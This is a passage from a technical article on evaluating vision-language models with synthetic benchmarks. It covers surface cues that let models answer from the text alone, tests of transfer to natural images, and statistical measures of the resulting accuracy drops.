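No model is scored on a question it trained on, so memorising individual answers can't raise its score. The subtraction removes what the model could already answer, leaving what it learned from the other test questions. With Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, the procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
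|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

The two benchmarks with the largest gains both use question templates. One of them, VSI-Bench from *Thinking in Space* (2024), tests spatial understanding with questions about 288 real videos of homes, offices and factories. Using real footage did not prevent the gain, because the language model was not given the videos. Filling in templates from a list of objects can produce the same kind of cue whether the images are rendered or filmed.

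The cues are easy to see once someone looks for them. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Some cues are also facts about the world. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size well without looking at it.

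This check can't replace the ordinary text-only test. Training on MMMU's questions taught the language model almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from knowledge it already had. The text-only test can't replace this check either. MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally safe in a zero-shot text-only test, with scores of 24.2 and 25.5, but fine-tuning adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

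#### What the cues do to a claim about training

These cues matter most when someone fine-tunes a model and reports an improvement. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 training questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes, and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they withheld the video, the score rose almost as much, by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. The improvement is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned anything about space, though someone who saw only the first result would probably conclude that it had become much better at spatial reasoning.

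In a more extreme example from medicine, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on the text of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. The model was given no X-rays, yet on the hidden test set it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

Anyone with a generator can make as many questions as they want, so training on a separate training set, as Asadi and colleagues did, is a natural option. Brown and colleagues recommend using the test set as well, because it can have its own cues, whether from chance in a small sample or from people's choices about which questions to keep.

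#### Finding the cue and judging the result

The Test-set Stress-Test shows that a cue exists but doesn't identify it. To identify it, Brown and colleagues also use a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with features they chose by hand, such as the average size of each type of object in the training folds. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, that average accounted for almost all of the forest's predictive power. The forest trains in seconds, but it is easy to leak the answer into its features. If shuffling the answers in the held-out fold changes any feature, the answer has leaked.

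Random folds can also make a cue look stronger than it is, because questions about the same scene may end up in both the training and test data. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene together, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Small gains are hard to interpret. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points measured by the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 measured by how often the model's top choice is right. On CV-Bench, the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and different fold assignments. A gain near zero doesn't show that a benchmark is free of surface cues, since a stronger language model might learn more from the same text.

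### Removing the questions that leak

Once a designer has scored each question for predictability, they can delete the most predictable ones. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, including those about objects close to the average size for their type. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 with text only and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the wider gap came from which questions they removed. An automated procedure that repeatedly deleted the most predictable questions and rescored the rest produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

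The pruned benchmark still has problems. A fine-tuned model scores 32.0 on it from text alone, well above the 20.3 that the same model scored before fine-tuning, so cues remain. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the pruned benchmark measures a different mix of abilities. The gap widened by more than four points for only two of the seven models tested, which had the highest text-only scores to begin with.

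Pruning based on the tested models' own answers has another side effect. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer on

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

of questions. Many of the deleted questions may therefore have been perfectly good. The filter also penalises a model for giving the same answer with and without the image, since all its text-only answers to the remaining questions were wrong. On a pruned set of five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues accordingly recommend the pruned sets only for comparing the models used to make them.

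For people with a generator, changing how it samples objects is better than deleting questions. They can make sizes vary more within each type and ensure that no object is usually the closer one, then run the checks again on the new questions.

### Withholding the question

Text-only tests can't detect cues in the pixels. For some benchmarks, a tester can look for these cues by giving a model the image without the question. He and Chen (2026) did this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* for benchmarks that test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer. They passed each image through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and trained a small network on the model's internal representation of the image to predict whether the question was answerable.

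On TUBench, one of these benchmarks, the network was right on more than 99% of the questions about tables, but only 60.9% of the time overall. TUBench's designers had made table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a model could spot the blanks without knowing which cell the question was about. Testers should therefore check each question type separately, because a nearly perfect cue in one type can be missed in the overall average.

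He and Chen built their own benchmark from unedited photographs and removed questions whose labels could be guessed from the wording. Networks trained on the text alone or the images alone then did no better than chance. The text result is unsurprising, though, because He and Chen had filtered the questions with the same kind of network. A different model might still find cues.

Testing a network on the images without the questions is a useful check only when the correct answer should depend on the question. If a benchmark always asks whether the shadow falls the wrong way, the image alone should be enough to answer. A network that does well could be using either the shadow's direction or a halo around the shadow.

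### Changing how the scene is made

To find out whether a model is responding to the shadow or the halo, a designer has to create the same violation in another way and check whether the model still recognises it. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this test. A model has to decide whether a rendered image breaks a rule of physics, name the violation, draw a box around the affected region and explain the problem.

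The benchmark has 500 scene families, rendered with Mitsuba 3. Each family has one clean image and ten violated ones, for a total of 5,500 images and eleven labels. The violations include a shadow in the wrong direction, a missing shadow, a floating object and a mirror that reflects the wrong object. To make each violated image, the generator changes one physical relation in the clean scene and keeps the rest as similar as it can. This stops a model from using features such as the colour of the room to tell the two images apart.

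Only one clean image per family counts towards the score, and it can't match all ten violations. Reflection violations need a reflective back wall, and impossible occlusion, in which a far object covers a nearer one, needs two objects. A reflective wall alone may therefore narrow down the label. The generator does render a separate clean version to check each type of violation, but these extra versions aren't scored.

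Esfahani and colleagues used 300 families for training and 50 for choosing between model versions. The other 150 form three test sets of 550 images each: a standard split, an appearance shift and a construction shift. The construction shift, which they call an intervention shift, keeps the look of the training scenes but uses a different construction method. For wrong shadows, for example, the generator can change the lighting or paste in a shadow from another render, and the training images use only one of these methods. They also matched the methods on the size of the affected region and the strength of the change, so that neither would be easier to notice for those reasons.

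#### Why 90.9% accuracy is worthless here

A program that calls every image "violated" is 90.9% accurate on the standard split, because ten of every eleven images are violated. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model, scored 88.4% zero-shot by doing nearly the same thing. It flagged 97% of the violated images and 98% of the clean ones.

For naming the violation, Esfahani and colleagues therefore use category macro-F1. The F1 score for one label is

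F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of images the model correctly gave that label, FP is the number it wrongly gave that label, and FN is the number of images with that label that it missed. Macro-F1 is the average over all eleven labels, each with equal weight. A program that gives every image in the standard split the same label gets 50 right and 500 wrong and misses none, so its F1 is 100/600, or 16.7%, on that label and zero on the other ten. Its macro-F1 is 1.5%, so this measure does not reward it for the imbalance.

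#### How far accuracy fell

Esfahani and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the training scenes. On the standard split, LLaVA reached a category macro-F1 of 64.0, InternVL3.5-8B 66.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 67.8. They report the two shifts only for LLaVA.

| LLaVA after fine-tuning | Clean or violated (macro-F1) | Eleven labels (macro-F1) | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 94.8 | 64.0 | 77.4% |
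| Appearance shift | 86.7 | 52.4 | 68.3% |
| Construction shift | 77.9 | 40.8 | 58.9% |

On the eleven labels, the new construction methods lowered LLaVA's score by 23.2 points, twice as much as the new appearance did. The drop is too big to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals, computed by resampling whole scene families, extend at most 2.6 points either way. LLaVA learned something that carries over, because its score of 40.8 is still far above the 1.5 it would get by always giving the same answer.

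The result does not show how much of the drop is due to shortcuts. Violations made by the new methods might be harder to see, even with the affected area and the strength of the change matched. Human scores on the construction shift could help settle this, because if people also did much worse there, difficulty would explain part of LLaVA's drop. But the three human raters saw only images from the standard split, where they reached 82.0 on the eleven labels. It is also unclear whether the other two models, which did slightly better on the standard split, would lose as much.

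Some labels seem to be a problem even without a shift. In an earlier pilot, the fine-tuned LLaVA recognised none of the images with impossible occlusion, and none in which the shading and the shadow implied different lights. Esfahani and colleagues attribute this to confusion with two similar labels, floating objects and wrong shadow direction, but their figures imply that LLaVA almost never gave either of those labels wrongly. Whatever the cause, an overall score can hide complete failure on particular labels, so it is worth reporting the score for each label separately.

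#### Edited photographs

Esfahani and colleagues also tested LLaVA on PICABench, whose images did not come from their generator. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) designed PICABench to evaluate image-editing models. An editing model receives a photograph and an instruction. If the instruction is to remove an object, for example, the model should also remove the object's shadow and reflection. Another model then answers yes-or-no questions about marked regions of the result. The test images are therefore edited photographs, which can have their own editing traces.

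After training only on the rendered scenes, LLaVA answered 38.6% of PICABench's questions correctly. Its boxes overlapped the marked regions by 22.7% on average, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Adding 20,000 examples from PICA-100K, Pu and colleagues' training set, raised these figures to 49.1% and 34.8%. Pu and colleagues made the images in PICA-100K with AI image and video generators, so the set contains no photographs.

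The difference between these figures and the synthetic ones is not a transfer gap. PICABench covers a broader range of physical effects and doesn't use the eleven labels, so LLaVA has no category macro-F1 on it. The 77.4% on the standard split is the share of written explanations that human raters judged correct, while the 38.6% is the share of PICABench questions answered correctly. On rendered scenes, the box surrounds the region affected by the violation, but on PICABench it surrounds the region the question is about.

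The PICABench figures are also hard to interpret on their own. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing would score 50%, which is better than LLaVA did before or after the extra training. This is partly because 14.2% of its outputs were unusable before the extra training and 8.6% after. The answer key is another problem because, in Pu and colleagues' procedure, it describes what a successful edit should look like, and a mismatch counts against the editing model. If the edit failed, a model that correctly reports what is in the picture will disagree with the key. Esfahani and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with such cases. Their results on edited photographs give little reason to think that LLaVA's training transferred, but we can't tell from them how much was lost.

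### Searching for scenes that fool a model

Both shifts test changes that the designer thought of in advance. An older approach lets a program search for scenes that a model gets wrong. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) did this with seven models trained on CLEVR, most of which scored above 90% on it. They trained a second network to move the objects in a scene so that the model would change its answer. After each move, CLEVR's program recalculated the correct answer from the scene graph, and the researchers discarded the scene if that answer had changed. They also rejected scenes that broke CLEVR's rules on spacing and visibility, so CLEVR's generator could have produced the scenes they kept.

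Training the second network on ten questions at a time lowered average accuracy from 96.2% to 83.9% for a model called FiLM and from 99.7% to 93.7% for MDETR, the strongest model. The search was much less effective on larger sets. With 1,000 questions at a time, no model lost more than 3% of its accuracy on average.

Errors in perceiving the image do not explain all of these failures. One of the seven models received the exact list of objects and positions instead of an image, and its accuracy still fell from 96.8% to 89.3%. People seemed to handle the rearranged scenes well. In a small test with 20 pairs of scenes, they recognised 91% of the cases in which the answer had stayed the same, all of which a model had got wrong.

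Moving the objects at random, with up to 5,000 attempts per question, barely affected the models' accuracy, and the two strongest models lost none. Scenes that cause errors must therefore be rare, so a standard split does not reveal them, and accuracy on them is a poor estimate of how often a model will fail on ordinary scenes. The search is more useful for finding examples that a designer can inspect for a common cause. Counting questions, for instance, were among the easiest to disrupt.

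## Choosing natural images that ask the same question

A transfer test needs a second set of images to compare with the synthetic ones. If a model scores lower on photographs than on rendered scenes, the type of image is the likely cause only if little else differs between the two sets. The main options, from the closest match to the loosest, are:

| Second set of images | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
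| A physical replica of each synthetic scene | Someone has to build and photograph every scene | Works only for small scenes that people can build |
| The same concept shown in photographs | Someone has to find or take photographs that fit each concept | Photographs add clutter, and some concepts are hard to photograph |
| The same task on collected photographs | Collecting and labelling the photographs | The photographs may show different, easier concepts |
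| A separate benchmark on a related skill | Almost none | Questions, answer options and scoring usually all differ |
| AI-generated photorealistic pictures | Little per picture, plus human checking | They are not natural images, and the content may be wrong |

A separate benchmark takes little work, but it can't show how much accuracy a model has lost. Esfahani and colleagues' test on PICABench has this limitation.

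### Rebuilding the scenes

For one of their tasks, counting chess pieces, Arnould and colleagues recreated 80 of their rendered scenes on a real board and photographed them. They used ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight. The question and the correct answers stayed the same, so the two sets differ only in things like the look of the pieces, the light and the camera.

They then tested eight models on both sets, using six combinations of prompt wording. For each model, they averaged the results at each number of pieces, which gave eight values for the rendered scenes and eight for the real ones, and calculated how closely the two series agreed. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values, while Pearson's measures how close the paired values come to a straight line.

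| Model | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, LLaMA-4-Scout, LLaMA-4-Maverick, LLaMA3.2-Vision, Mistral 3.1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.64 | 0.75 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The paper's main text says they are between average predictions, while its appendix says average accuracies. If they are predictions, a high correlation is almost guaranteed, because any model that counts roughly right will give higher answers for eight pieces than for two in both sets. If they are accuracies, a high correlation is more informative, because it means the same numbers of pieces were hard in both sets. Either way, a model that scored 30 points lower on the real scenes at every count would have a perfect correlation. Each correlation also compares one model with itself, so it can't show whether the models rank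 in the same order on both sets.

Arnould and colleagues attribute the low correlations to smaller or less capable models. That explanation doesn't fit the two Gemma models. The 12B version is larger than the 4B version and counted rendered pieces more accurately, but its correlation was lower.

Replicas suit chess pieces because anyone can buy a set and arrange it. They are much less suitable for a benchmark about impossible scenes, since nobody can photograph a shadow that falls the wrong way. For places too large to build, researchers can instead scan a real room, such as a robot laboratory, and render the scan.

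### Showing the same concept in photographs

If the scenes can't be rebuilt, a designer can keep the concept and change everything else. The best example uses Bongard problems, visual puzzles devised by Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what the left-hand pictures have in common that the right-hand ones lack. In one puzzle, a triangle is above a circle in every left-hand picture and below it in every right-hand one. People drew the originals by hand, so they aren't strictly a synthetic benchmark, but they raise the same doubt about why a model fails. It may be unable to find the rule, or it may have seen few such drawings in training.

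Two earlier sets of Bongard problems used photographs. Bongard HOI shows people doing things with objects, such as driving a car, and Bongard-OpenWorld has concepts such as the top of a snow-covered mountain. Models did much better on these than on the drawings, but Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the comparison is not meaningful because the photographs show different concepts. The higher scores therefore don't show that the drawn style was the problem, since a model can recognise a car without understanding "above".

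They therefore built Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 problems that show the original abstract concepts in photographs. GPT-4o described each concept in ten ways that suited real scenes, a program searched a photo library for matching pictures, and GPT-4o chose the ones that fitted. This worked poorly, producing only 12 of the final problems without manual changes. The researchers replaced some pictures by hand in another 24, chose all the pictures for 17 more, and built and photographed scenes for the last seven.

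The table gives the share of problems for which each model stated the right rule. The models first described each picture separately and then worked from the descriptions. This was generally the most successful of the three main methods.

| Model | Drawings | Bongard HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 42% | 46% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15% | 45% | 57% | 8.3% |
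| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21% | 40% | 32% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 44% | 53% | 21.7% |

The advantage of photographs disappeared when they showed the same kind of concept as the drawings. Three of the four models did worse on them than on the drawings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same. The four open models that Małkiński and colleagues tested solved at most one of the 60 photographic problems. Thirty people, mostly students, solved 65% on average, so the concepts were recognisable. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models did poorly on the drawings because of a broader difficulty with abstract concepts, not because of the drawn style.

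That conclusion is reasonable, with two reservations. The sets still don't match exactly, because the score for drawings covers 100 problems and the score for photographs covers 60. Two separate difficulties could also produce similar scores. Models might struggle with the drawings because the style is unfamiliar, and with the photographs because irrelevant detail hides the concept.

Some evidence suggests that the photographs were harder. In an easier version of the task, models chose the rule from a list. With two options, InternVL2.5-78B, a large open model, scored 86% on the drawings and 88% on the photographs, but with sixteen options it scored 70% on the drawings and 38% on the photographs. The human results can't show which set was harder, because the 30 people saw only the photographs. Still, the scores rule out the explanation that these models could name the concepts if they appeared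 in photographs.

### Using generated pictures instead

Sixty problems are too few for many purposes, and finding more photographs by hand is slow. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, used AI to expand 54 of the 60 problems into 5,400. One model described the existing photographs, a language model wrote new descriptions of the same concept, and the image generator Flux.1-dev turned them into realistic pictures. Bongard-RWR+ therefore contains no photographs, so it does not test transfer to natural images.

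Unlike a program that renders a scene graph, an AI image generator doesn't guarantee that the picture matches its label. Two people reviewed every picture, and Pawlonka and colleagues discarded 30.2% of them. To measure the effect of the rejected pictures, they built problems with two pictures on each side, one accepted and one rejected. The four models' accuracy was 3.9 to 8.6 points lower, on average, on these problems than on problems with only accepted pictures. The review also eliminated six of the original problems, because the generator couldn't produce enough good pictures for them. If the concepts that are hard to draw are also hard to recognise, removing them makes the test easier.

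The larger benchmark also adds less variety than its size suggests. The team made 100 problems from each original by pairing each of ten left sides with each of ten right sides, so every side appears in ten problems. The benchmark covers 49 concepts, compared with 55 in Bongard-RWR. It gives a more precise estimate of how models do on those 49 concepts but provides little information about others.

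Pawlonka and colleagues tested whether generated pictures could stand in for photographs by having models choose the rule from a list for each type of image. Accuracy fell similarly on both as the list got longer. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since longer lists make almost any multiple-choice task harder.

#### The image generator makes a difference

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares generated and real images more directly. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as where the food in a picture is a popular street snack, and illustrated them with 4,916 generated pictures. For 100 of the facts behind the questions, they assembled three sets of pictures: one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of real images that people found through web searches. They tested three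 models on each set.

| Model | Curated photographs | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| Average | 76.3% | 55.0% | 74.7% |

Average accuracy was 21.3 points lower with the older generator's pictures than with photographs, but only 1.7 points lower with the newer generator's. A tester using the older generator's pictures would have badly underestimated all three models. The check is therefore worth repeating for each generator and each subject.

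Tan and colleagues conclude that the newer pictures are a valid proxy for real ones. The result is encouraging, but 100 questions are too few to show that the two are equivalent. If swapping the pictures changed whether a model was right on ten questions, with gains and losses equally likely, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points (√10) between its two scores.

The pictures may also contain a surface cue. The instructions to the image generator named the country, which was the answer the model later had to give, so the generator could have added flags, buildings or landscapes that revealed it. When asked where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose North Korea from the text alone and Greece, the correct answer, when shown a picture. A chessboard doesn't suggest Greece, so something else in the picture may have helped. Photographs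 from a web search can contain similar clues, which might be one reason the scores were so close.

Generated pictures are probably safer for testing recognition than for testing judgements of exact relations. Three people checked 500 of Tan and colleagues' pictures and judged 5.4% to be bad, whereas Pawlonka and colleagues discarded 30.2% of theirs. The two teams used different generators and standards, but it is easier to draw a recognisable plate of food than six pictures in which every arrow points the same way. In a benchmark about shadows, a generated picture with a slightly wrong shadow would have the wrong label, however realistic it looked.

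### What has to match

Whichever images a designer chooses, the following should be the same in both sets, or as close as possible:

- **The question.** Even a change of wording can matter. Tan and colleagues asked about the same facts in two ways without pictures, either giving the country and asking for the food, for example, or giving the food and asking for the country. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.1% on the first version and 49.1% on the second.
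- **The answer options.** On Bongard-RWR+, InternVL2.5-78B chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen. The wrong options should also be equally plausible in both sets.
- **The chance level.** Always giving the most common answer should score about the same on both sets, which the same number of options doesn't guarantee. Correcting for chance afterwards helps, but can't repair a difference in the questions.
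- **The difficulty.** GPT-4.1 counted one to four rendered chess pieces correctly 94% of the time, but ten or more only 54% of the time. If the photographs simply had more pieces, this could look like a failure to transfer. Designers can match measurable features such as the number of objects, and test people on both sets to catch differences they didn't think of.
- **The resolution and framing.** When Małkiński and colleagues cropped their photographs to squares and resized them, the number of problems for which InternVL2-8B sorted two new pictures onto the correct sides rose from 16 to 29 out of 60. The concepts had not changed.
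- **The scoring.** Małkiński and colleagues used models to judge written answers, and their first instructions accepted too many wrong ones. Using the first instructions for drawings and the corrected ones for photographs would have created a gap by itself.

### A poor match: SalBench

SalBench shows how much can go wrong when these conditions aren't met. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to test whether models notice things that stand out to people. Its synthetic part has 2,514 images of shapes in a seven-by-seven grid, where one shape differs from the rest. Its natural part has 2,001 photographs of several similar objects, one of which stands out. In both parts, the model has to name the feature that makes the object different.

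The table shows zero-shot scores for three of the strongest models tested. F1 here is the average over the possible features. An exact match means the model named all the right features and no others.

| Model | Grids, F1 | Photographs, F1 | Grids, exact match | Photographs, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 48.2 | 86.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 47.6 | 89.2% | 45.2% |
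| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8 | 41.6 | 89.1% | 14.3% |

These figures come from the paper's results tables, because its running text sometimes differs from them. For example, GPT-4o's F1 on the grids with five solved examples is 70.9 in the text and 86.0 in the table. The models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

Claude's F1 is 38.5 points lower on the photographs than on the grids, and Dahou and colleagues take drops like this as a sign that models have trouble with the complexity of real images. But the two tasks are different. On the grids, the answer is always exactly one of three features: colour, orientation or size. On the photographs, there are seven possible features, including shape, pattern, focus and location, and several can apply at once, so there are 127 possible answers instead of three. A model that notices the odd object's colour but misses its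 slightly different shape gets no credit for an exact match, an error it can't make on the grids because only one feature applies.

The features are also unevenly distributed in the photographs. In 37% of them the odd object differs only in colour, and in another 47% it differs in colour and something else. A model that always answered "colour" would get an exact match on 37% of the photographs, only 3.6 points below Claude. One small model, Idefics2-8B, seems to have done almost exactly this. It got an exact match on 37.1%, with an F1 of 91.9 for colour and less than 20 for every other feature. Dahou and colleagues describe its result as unexpectedly strong.

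It might seem fairer to compare only the features that appear in both parts, but F1 also depends on how common a feature is. Orientation is the answer for about a third of the grids but applies to only 8% of the photographs. Suppose a model notices an odd orientation 85% of the time and wrongly reports one 8% of the time, on both kinds of image. Its F1 for orientation would be

2(0.283) / (2(0.283) + 0.053 + 0.050) = 85%

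on the grids, and

2(0.068) / (2(0.068) + 0.074 + 0.012) = 61%

on the photographs. The model is equally good at both, yet its score falls by 24 points. Claude's actual F1 for orientation fell from 83.4 to 40.0, so rarity could explain a large part of the drop, though perhaps not all of it. Colour has the opposite problem. Claude's F1 for colour was about 95 on both parts, but always answering "colour" would score about 91 on the photographs and only about 50 on the grids.

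The choice of score also changes how the models compare. On the photographs, Qwen2-VL-72B is 6 points behind GPT-4o in F1 but 31 points behind in exact matches, probably because it listed too many features. Giving it five solved examples raised its exact matches from 14.3% to 39.5%, but its F1 by only about two points. The examples may have helped it judge how many features to name more than they helped it recognize them.

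Difficulty isn't matched either, and it varies widely within the grids. GPT-4o identified size as the difference 93.3% of the time when the odd shape was much larger or smaller than the others, but only 36.8% of the time when the shapes were close in size. That 56.5-point gap within the grids is larger than GPT-4o's gap between the grids and the photographs.

The photographs could still support a better test. A tester could keep only those in which the odd object differs only in colour, only in orientation or only in size, offer the same three options as for the grids, make each option correct equally often and count exact matches. There are about 740 photographs to choose from for colour but at most 160 for orientation, and fewer after removing those with a second difference. The tester would probably have to take some new photographs.

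## Measuring the drop in accuracy

Suppose a model scores 80% on a synthetic benchmark and 70% on photographs chosen to match it. The simplest measure of the drop is the difference, ten percentage points. Other measures can give a drop of a different size, or no drop at all.

In the table, *a* is the model's accuracy, *h* is people's accuracy and *c* is the score expected from guessing, all as fractions. The letter *s* marks the synthetic images and *n* marks the natural ones.

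| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw drop | aₛ − aₙ |
| Relative drop | (aₛ − aₙ) / aₛ |
| Chance-corrected drop | (aₛ − cₛ)/(1 − cₛ) − (aₙ − cₙ)/(1 − cₙ) |
| Excess drop | (aₛ − aₙ) − (hₛ − hₙ) |

### Raw and relative drops

The raw drop is enough when both sets offer the same answer options and people find them equally easy. The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the model lost, so falls from 90% to 60% and from 45% to 30% are both relative drops of a third. The relative drop can mislead near the chance level. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 30% to 25% has lost its whole advantage over guessing, but its relative drop is only 17%.

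A model with a larger relative drop can still be the better choice. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) compared standard vision-language models with versions that reason through intermediate visual steps before answering. On corrupted images, the reasoning models had an average relative drop of 26.3%, against 18.6% for the standard ones. But the reasoning models were more accurate on those images in 79 of 96 comparisons, because they had started from a higher score. Reports of a drop should therefore include the accuracy on both the original and the corrupted images.

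All of these measures also record only the net change. If a model gets 20 of 100 scenes wrong only in the photographs and 15 wrong only in the renders, its accuracy is five points lower on the photographs, although its result changed on 35 scenes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. With matched pairs of images, a tester can count the changes in each direction.

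### Correcting for guessing

The chance correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, which gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Say the synthetic questions in the opening example had two options and the questions about photographs had four. The corrected scores are

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

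and

(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60,

so the ten-point drop vanishes.

But models don't always guess at random. If a model knows 60% of the answers to four-option questions and can rule out two wrong options on the rest, it will score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%, which corrects to 73%. This kind of partial knowledge isn't possible on a two-option question, because a model that can rule out the wrong option knows the answer, so the correction can make the photographs look easier than they were. It also can't make up for a mismatch as large as SalBench's.

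Correcting for chance also magnifies random error, because it divides by 1 − c, where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. An uncertainty of two points in the raw score becomes four points with two answer options and about 2.7 points with four.

### Subtracting the human drop

Photographs may simply be harder to make out than rendered scenes, for people as well as models. If people fall from 96% to 86% and a model falls from 90% to 60% on the same items, the model's raw drop is 30 points and its excess drop is

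(90 − 60) − (96 − 86) = 20 points.

The subtraction treats a point lost near the top of the scale as equal to a point lost further down, which is debatable. In this example, people's error rate rises from 4% to 14%, or 3.5 times, and the model's rises from 10% to 40%, or 4 times. By this measure, the model's performance worsened only slightly more than people's did.

People and models also find different things hard. On the distorted images in *LAION-C* (2025), models usually matched or beat people when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the picture. If models' accuracy drops only slightly more than people's on photographs full of partly hidden objects, their strength with hidden objects might therefore be concealing a weakness elsewhere.

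Calculating the excess drop requires human scores on both sets, but many studies collect them on only one. For this reason, it cannot be calculated for the two shifts that Esfahani and colleagues tested.

### Uncertainty when images come in families

Each of Esfahani and colleagues' three test sets has 550 images, in 50 families of 11. Images in one family can share a room, a camera angle and objects, so a model that misreads the scene may get several of them wrong. If so, treating the 550 images as independent overstates how precise the score is.

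Let *m* be the number of images in a family and *r* the correlation between a model's results on two images from the same family. The variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r.

With 11 images per family and a correlation of 0.3 between images in the same family, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4. The 550 images then provide as much information as about 137 independent ones, and the confidence interval is twice as wide. For an accuracy of 64%, it grows from about 4 points either way to about 8.

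A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

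The usual way to allow for families is to resample them whole:

1. Draw 50 families at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 11 images each time a family appears.
3. Calculate the score, or the drop, from these images.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this procedure. If each rendered scene has a matching photograph, the two should stay together in the resampling. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions applies equally well to one model on matched images:

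SE(drop) = √(SEₛ² + SEₙ² − 2q·SEₛ·SEₙ),

where *q* is the correlation between the model's results on a scene and on its photograph. If both standard errors are 3 points, the drop has a standard error of 4.2 points when the results are unrelated and 3.0 when *q* is 0.5. Matched photographs therefore make the estimate more precise as well as fairer.

Resampling by family can also narrow an interval. Esfahani and colleagues' intervals for the eleven labels extend at most 2.6 points either way, while the ordinary formula gives about 4 points for an accuracy of 64% on 550 independent images. The comparison is rough because their score is a macro-F1 averaged over three training runs. But every family contains each label exactly once, and in the pilot LLaVA almost always recognised some labels and never recognised others, so its score would vary little from family to family.

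Even an interval that allows for grouping may be unreliable when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and proposes Bayesian alternatives, including one for grouped questions.

### How choosing the images can create a drop

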